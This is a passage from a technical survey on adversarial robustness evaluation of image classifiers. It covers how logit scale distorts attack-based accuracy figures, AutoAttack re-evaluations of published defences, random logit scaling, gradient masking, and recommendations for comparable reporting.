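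With the substitute, the CIFAR-100 mixture had 41.80% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Bai and colleagues removed the bypass, so that all of the robust classifier's gradient passed through the transformation, accuracy was 42.97%. Both attacks used the standard classifier's ordinary probabilities, so the zero temperature cannot explain the difference. The transformation also flattens some parts of the logit range and stretches others, so the difference does not measure the effect of logit scale alone.

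The gap of 1.17 percentage points is small, but it reverses the comparison with the original robust classifier, which has 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. The mixture would seem 0.30 points more robust than the original without the bypass, but is 0.87 points less robust when the bypass is used. Its clean accuracy is higher, at 83.08% compared with the original's 75.22%.

AutoAttack's built-in warning would probably not have been triggered here. According to the adaptive smoothing paper by Bai and colleagues, AutoAttack flags a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by at least 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks. That is 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. In the MixedNUTS experiment without the bypass, Square Attack found only 12 images that the other attacks had missed, although attacking with the substitute gradient caused a further 117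 to be misclassified. With the bypass, Square Attack found no additional images.

Bai and colleagues also built a version that works with unmodified attack software. It outputs

substitute + detach( real − substitute )

The substitute's values cancel, so the attack receives the real mixture's logits. The detached part contributes no gradient, so backpropagation goes through the substitute. The table compares accuracy under the two attacks with the published AutoAttack accuracy of each robust classifier on its own.

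| Dataset | Robust classifier alone | Mixture, substitute gradient | Mixture, detached version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 69.71% | 70.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 41.80% | 41.91% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 58.50% | 58.62% |

The detached version is weaker on all three datasets, by at most 0.37 percentage points. Bai and colleagues note that the two gradients differ because the detached version computes its loss from the real mixture's logits. With the cross-entropy loss, the scale of those logits still determines how much weight each wrong class gets, even though the gradient bypasses most of the transformation. This could partly explain why the detached version is weaker. Rescaling the real mixture's final logits before running the detached version would test this.

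## Comparing robustness results across defences

Unlike range matching, which compares a network with a modified copy of itself, a table of defences compares networks that may share only a dataset. Each figure in the table is an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy. If the attack uses the cross-entropy loss, the logit scale affects how far that figure is above the true value, so two networks can appear in the wrong order even when the evaluator attacks both with the same settings.

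### A reversed ranking among ordinary networks

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found such a reversal between two small CIFAR-10 networks with no defence. One used batch normalisation, which standardises the values passed between layers. The table gives accuracy at a bound of 4/255, before and after a correction for near-zero loss.

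| Attack | Without batch norm | Corrected | With batch norm | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 19.50% | 10.79% | 28.66% | 9.93% |
| PGD | 2.55% | 1.68% | 6.26% | 0.10% |

Under ordinary PGD, batch normalisation seems to more than double robust accuracy, but after the correction, the network with batch normalisation is less robust than the one without it. Although neither network would be useful as a defence, a researcher relying on ordinary PGD would have wrongly concluded that batch normalisation helps.

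The correction applies only to images on which the ordinary attack failed. It replaces the correct label in the loss with the second most likely class and minimises the loss. Like other targeted attacks, it keeps a strong gradient when the softmax saturates, which then equals the gradient of the margin loss. To keep the comparison fair, Lee and Chandrakasan gave ordinary PGD as many random starts as the corrected procedure had attempts.

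Their measurements on the network without batch normalisation fit the thresholds for single precision. At a bound of 8/255, the average top-two margin was 7.20 for images on which the fast gradient sign method succeeded. It was 18.73 for images on which the attack failed, above the 16.6 at which a standard softmax loses the correct class's gradient term. The average gradient was about 60 times shorter for the images on which the attack failed. Adversarial images made on a second network also did slightly better than the white-box attack, leaving 13.22% accuracy compared with 14.04%.

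Lee and Chandrakasan also tried dividing the logits by 10, 50 and 100. Dividing by 10 worked better than dividing by 100 in all 12 combinations of attack and bound they tested. Dividing by 100 creates a different problem because it shrinks a margin of 18.73 to about 0.19, where the wrong classes get nearly equal weight. Targeting the second most likely class worked better than any of the three divisors in almost every case.

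Training choices that affect the size of the weights also affect how much the correction matters. Weight decay penalises large weights, which tends to keep logits small. Under PGD at 4/255, the correction lowered accuracy by 0.87 percentage points for the network without weight decay and by 0.19 points for the same network with it. It lowered accuracy by 4.51 points for a network four times as wide, also without weight decay.

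Distortions were larger in comparisons between networks of different sizes. Under an l2 attack, a network 16 times as wide as the smallest one seemed 10.14 points more robust. Correcting for near-zero loss and non-differentiable operations reduced the advantage to 0.41 points. In another experiment, removing 92.5% of a large network's weights in stages seemed to lower robust accuracy by more than 25 points. The corrected drop was only about one point, because near-zero loss had inflated the original network's accuracy.

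When they repeated the pruning with weight decay, robust accuracy seemed to rise by 3.5 points, but the corrected rise was less than 0.4. They attribute this second error to PGD needing more steps on the pruned networks, so logit scale does not explain it. Two research groups could have run the same pruning experiment with different training settings and reached opposite, incorrect conclusions.

### Logit distributions in published defences

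The same problem affects networks trained to resist attacks. The four irregular networks in the survey by Schwinn and colleagues are listed below, with accuracy under APGD using cross-entropy and using their Jitter loss.

| Network | Irregularity | Cross-entropy | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | Very large logits, high confidence | 19.12% | 0.02% |
| Jin and Rinard | Logits near zero | 52.33% | 7.54% |
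| Pang and colleagues, hypersphere embedding | Logits near zero, irregular gradients | 61.62% | 54.48% |
| Ding and colleagues, MMA | High confidence, irregular gradients | 50.13% | 47.85% |

The first and last networks in the table gave their predicted class an average probability of 0.948, compared with 0.666 for the other networks, excluding the two with logits near zero. To find irregular gradients, Schwinn and colleagues compared the directions of each network's gradients on clean images. For most networks, the pattern differed clearly between images that every network classified correctly under attack and images that every network got wrong, but it barely differed for the last two networks.

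All four defences had a gap of more than seven points between standard PGD and stronger attacks, and some ranked differently under the stronger attacks. Of the 13 surveyed networks trained without extra data, the one with hypersphere embedding ranked first under cross-entropy and third under Jitter. Jin and Rinard's network beat five others under cross-entropy but only one under Jitter.

However, an unusual logit distribution does not always explain an overestimate. On the MMA network, Croce and Hein measured 50.12% accuracy with cross-entropy and 50.26% with the untargeted DLR loss, so removing the dependence on scale made almost no difference. Accuracy fell to 41.74% when they targeted each of nine wrong classes in turn, which means the main problem was the choice of class.

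### How far AutoAttack lowered published figures

Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 networks from 35 papers with AutoAttack. For the 49 networks without random components, robust accuracy fell by a median of 3.9 percentage points from the published figure, and for eight of them it fell by more than 30 points. In the nine tests of randomised defences, it fell by 5.9 to 37.7 points.

These reductions changed many rankings. Seven CIFAR-10 networks had higher published accuracy at 8/255 than the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, but lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows how accuracy fell as the attack changed.

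| Network | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, untargeted DLR | APGD, DLR with nine targets | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues, ResNet-32 | 55.0% | 57.07% | 44.56% | 43.50% | 43.48% |
| Ding and colleagues, MMA | 47.18% | 50.12% | 50.26% | 41.74% | 41.44% |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
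| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23% | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Wang and Zhang, first | 58.6% | 59.09% | 40.33% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
| Wang and Zhang, second | 66.9% | 69.62% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 26.93% |

For Pang and colleagues' ResNet-32, nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from changing the loss, so logit scale is a plausible cause. This network was trained adversarially with the same training loss as the ResNet-110 that has enormous logits. For the last five networks, changing the loss and targeting several classes both contributed to the drop. Even the effect of changing the loss may have little to do with a constant logit scale. In a separate test on the second network by Wang and Zhang, accuracy was still 65.76% under an attack using the margin loss, whose sign steps are also unaffected by a constant scale.

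The amount by which AutoAttack lowers a published robust accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of logit scale in general. On the neural level sets network, an attack using cross-entropy loss overestimates robust accuracy by about 39 points, yet AutoAttack lowered the published figure by only 2.95 points, from 43.17% to 40.22%. The original evaluation must have used an attack that avoided the scale problem.

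The opposite happened with the network by Mustafa and colleagues, which has very large logits. AutoAttack lowered its published accuracy from 32.32% to 0.28%, but APGD with ordinary cross-entropy had already lowered it to 8.16%. Most of the published robustness therefore disappeared without any change to the loss. (Schwinn and colleagues got 19.12% on this network with nominally the same attack, so the result seems to depend on details of the implementation.)

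### Checking a result for scale effects

An evaluator can test for a scale problem with five checks, starting with the cheapest. The first two require no attack.

1. **Margin histogram.** Plot the top-two margins for clean images that the network classifies correctly. If most lie between about 1 and 10, scale is unlikely to cause a large error. In single precision, margins above 16.6 put the correct class's gradient term at risk, and margins above 103 remove the whole gradient. If most margins are far below 1, PGD probably gives the wrong classes nearly equal weight. A histogram is safer than an average, which can hide a group of images with very large margins.

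2. **Share of zero gradient entries.** Compute the cross-entropy gradient on the same images and count the entries that are exactly zero. If almost all are zero, PGD cannot move and its result says nothing about robustness. A low share rules out complete underflow but neither of the other two scale problems. If dividing the logits does not bring the gradient back, the zeros probably come from an earlier layer, such as a saturated tanh.

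3. **Robust accuracy over a sweep of scales.** Repeat PGD with the logits multiplied by constants that bring the median margin to, say, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. If accuracy falls when the logits shrink, the original logits were saturating the softmax. If it falls when they grow, the original gradient was spread over too many classes. Little change across the middle of the range suggests that a constant scale is not the main problem. Adversarial images found at any scale also fool the original network, so the evaluator can count an image as robust only if it survives at every scale.

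4. **A scale-invariant loss.** Run the same search with DLR or another invariant loss. A result close to the lowest one in the sweep suggests that the sweep has dealt with the scale problem. A much lower result points to a scale that varies between images or to a better choice of wrong class. If the invariant loss does worse, it may simply be harder to maximise on this network, and the lower figure from the sweep stands. The MMA network shows why this check should include several target classes.

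5. **A gradient-free attack.** Run Square Attack on the images that survived. If it fools many of them, the gradient attacks were failing for some reason, which may or may not be scale. If it fools none, the evidence is weaker, because random search is usually less efficient. On the network by Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack left 53.10% accuracy and APGD with cross-entropy left 44.75%.

Croce and Hein's results indicate how sensitive the last check is. They tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and APGD with cross-entropy overestimated the robust accuracy of seven by more than ten points relative to AutoAttack. Square Attack alone did better than APGD on five of those seven and on none of the other 18. The check would have missed the other two, Kim and Wang's network and one of Wang and Zhang's two, whose robust accuracy was overestimated by 22 and 30 points respectively.

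### Why a constant scale does not affect Square Attack

Square Attack decides whether to keep a change to the image by comparing the network's scores before and after it. *Random Logit Scaling* writes the rule for this kind of search as

h = J(x + μu) − J(x)

where u is the proposed change, μ is its size and J is the correct class's score minus the best wrong-class score. The attack keeps the change if h is zero or negative. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant α multiplies h by α, which leaves its sign the same. With the same random numbers, the attack therefore produces the same sequence of images at every scale.

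This holds when J uses logits. If a service returns only probabilities, a large logit scale can make the top probability round to 1 both before and after the change, in which case comparing them gives no information.

### Random logit scaling

The argument also requires α to be the same for both scores. *Random Logit Scaling* breaks this condition by drawing a new multiplier m from a uniform distribution for every query. Suppose a change reduces the true margin from 2.0 to 1.9. If the multipliers for the two queries are 3 and 7, the attacker sees the margin rise from 6.0 to 13.3 and rejects a useful change.

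The paper tested the defence on ordinary networks, with 1,000 images, a bound of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the success rate of Square Attack.

| Network | No defence | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 59.85% | 43.05% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 34.42% | 21.56% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.74% | 41.38% |
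| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 59.55% | 48.52% |

In a further test on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, success rates for the ResNet-18 were higher, at 69.3% with the narrower range and 53.0% with the wider one. The defence makes the network's confidence less reliable. On the ResNet-18, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 2.7 to between 4.0 and 4.5 percentage points.

With the wider range, the successful attacks needed only about 14 to 127 queries on average. This would make sense if the attack stores the score of its best image so far. A low score then usually means that m was small, and after 100 queries a new draw has about a 1% chance of being smaller than all the earlier ones. The attack would rarely accept another change unless it fooled the network, so an attack that didn't succeed early would rarely succeed later.

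The paper also tests an adaptive attack that averages several replies for each image. In this test, which allowed only 1,000 steps, averaging ten replies instead of using one raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.48% to 55.48% with the narrower range and from 36.34% to 42.53% with the wider range. Averaging is an inefficient way to remove a random multiplier. With the wider range, the average of ten draws still has a relative standard deviation of about 18%, which hides the small improvements that the search relies on.

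The DLR loss suggests an attack that needs fewer queries. In the paper's threat model, the attacker receives the scaled logits, and the DLR loss is the same whatever multiplier the network draws. Square Attack with this loss should therefore need only one reply for each image it submits. If the service returned probabilities instead, large multipliers would often make the runner-up's probability underflow. For a true margin of 5 and the wider range, this would happen in about 98% of replies, and the attacker would have to repeat the query until the network drew a small multiplier.

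In the same paper, the ranking of random scaling and AAA, a competing defence, depends on how well the adaptive attack fits each one. AAA alters the logits deterministically so that the attacker's loss sometimes moves in the wrong direction. Square Attack succeeded on 45.80% of images against AAA, close to the 43.05% against random scaling with the wider range. The paper's adaptive attack, which reversed direction after every ten consecutive failures, succeeded on 81.42% of images against AAA.

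Random scaling gives no protection against white-box attackers, who can remove the multiplier, or against attackers who use only the predicted class. The paper acknowledges the second limit. A table based only on Square Attack would still place an otherwise undefended ResNet-18 with random scaling near adversarially trained networks.

### Gradient masking without a scale problem

Gradient attacks can fail even on a network that behaves the same at every logit scale. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. The denoiser is fully convolutional and differentiable, with a skip connection that carries the image past its layers, which normally helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser on adversarial images, for at most one epoch at a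 learning rate of around one millionth.

The combined network kept the classifier's clean accuracy, and PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered it by only a few percentage points. However, an attack that approximated part of the calculation on the backward pass succeeded on nearly every image.

A constant logit scale cannot be the cause of the masking, because the network also resisted FAB, which does not depend on logit scale. Boytsov and colleagues report checking for numerical anomalies too. They call the degree of masking remarkable because no component of the network would be expected to block gradients. Testing several logit scales or using a scale-invariant loss would probably not reveal this network's vulnerability.

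Square Attack was partly effective against it, so the fifth check can catch such a case. Boytsov and colleagues then defeated Square Attack too, by combining three of these networks and choosing one at random for each query. As with random logit scaling, the attacker compares scores that differ for reasons unrelated to the proposed change. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, the CIFAR-10 ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for it.

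AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised defences, but it contains only gradient attacks, which gradient masking defeats. According to Boytsov and colleagues, the standard version issues a warning when run on a randomised network, but users can easily miss this warning.

### Benchmark rules and comparable reporting

As Boytsov and colleagues described it in 2024, the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and does not accept randomised networks. Using AutoAttack removes most of the risk from a constant logit scale, because three of its four components do not depend on that scale. The ban on randomised networks excludes both the random ensemble and random logit scaling. Neither rule guarantees an accurate figure for a deterministic network whose gradients fail for another reason. Boytsov and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues, who found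 that AutoAttack had overestimated the accuracy of several networks, which was nearly zero under adaptive attacks.

A paper that compares defences should therefore run the same attacks on every network instead of copying published baselines. For each network, it should report the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean margins, the floating-point format, any rescaling, and whether the attack received logits or probabilities. It should also report the loss, the number of steps and restarts, the step size, and the exact bound. Croce and Hein list 8/255 and 0.031 separately, although they differ by only about 1%.

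Results for each attack are more useful than a single combined figure because they show whether attacks using cross-entropy and scale-invariant losses give different results. For a randomised defence, readers also need to know how many outputs the attack averaged and what the attacker knew about the randomness. An adaptive attack should target whatever is new in the defence.

The number of test images limits how small a difference a comparison can detect. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 images and about 1 point with 10,000. Publishing the result for every image allows a more precise comparison. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked 17 networks with APGD and the DLR loss, all 17 classified the same 3,319 of the 10,000 test images correctly and misclassified the same 2,471. The networks' results differed only on the other 4,210.

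Small differences remain hard to interpret even with these details, because accuracy under attack is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Lee and Chandrakasan attacked a CIFAR-10 network with a verified lower bound of 22.40% at 8/255. Ordinary PGD left 23.49% accuracy and their corrected attack left 22.86%. The difference came mainly from near-zero loss. To show that one defence is more robust than another on a test set, a researcher needs a lower bound for the first that exceeds an upper bound for the second. Few networks have a useful lower bound, so most published rankings compare only how well the attacks did.
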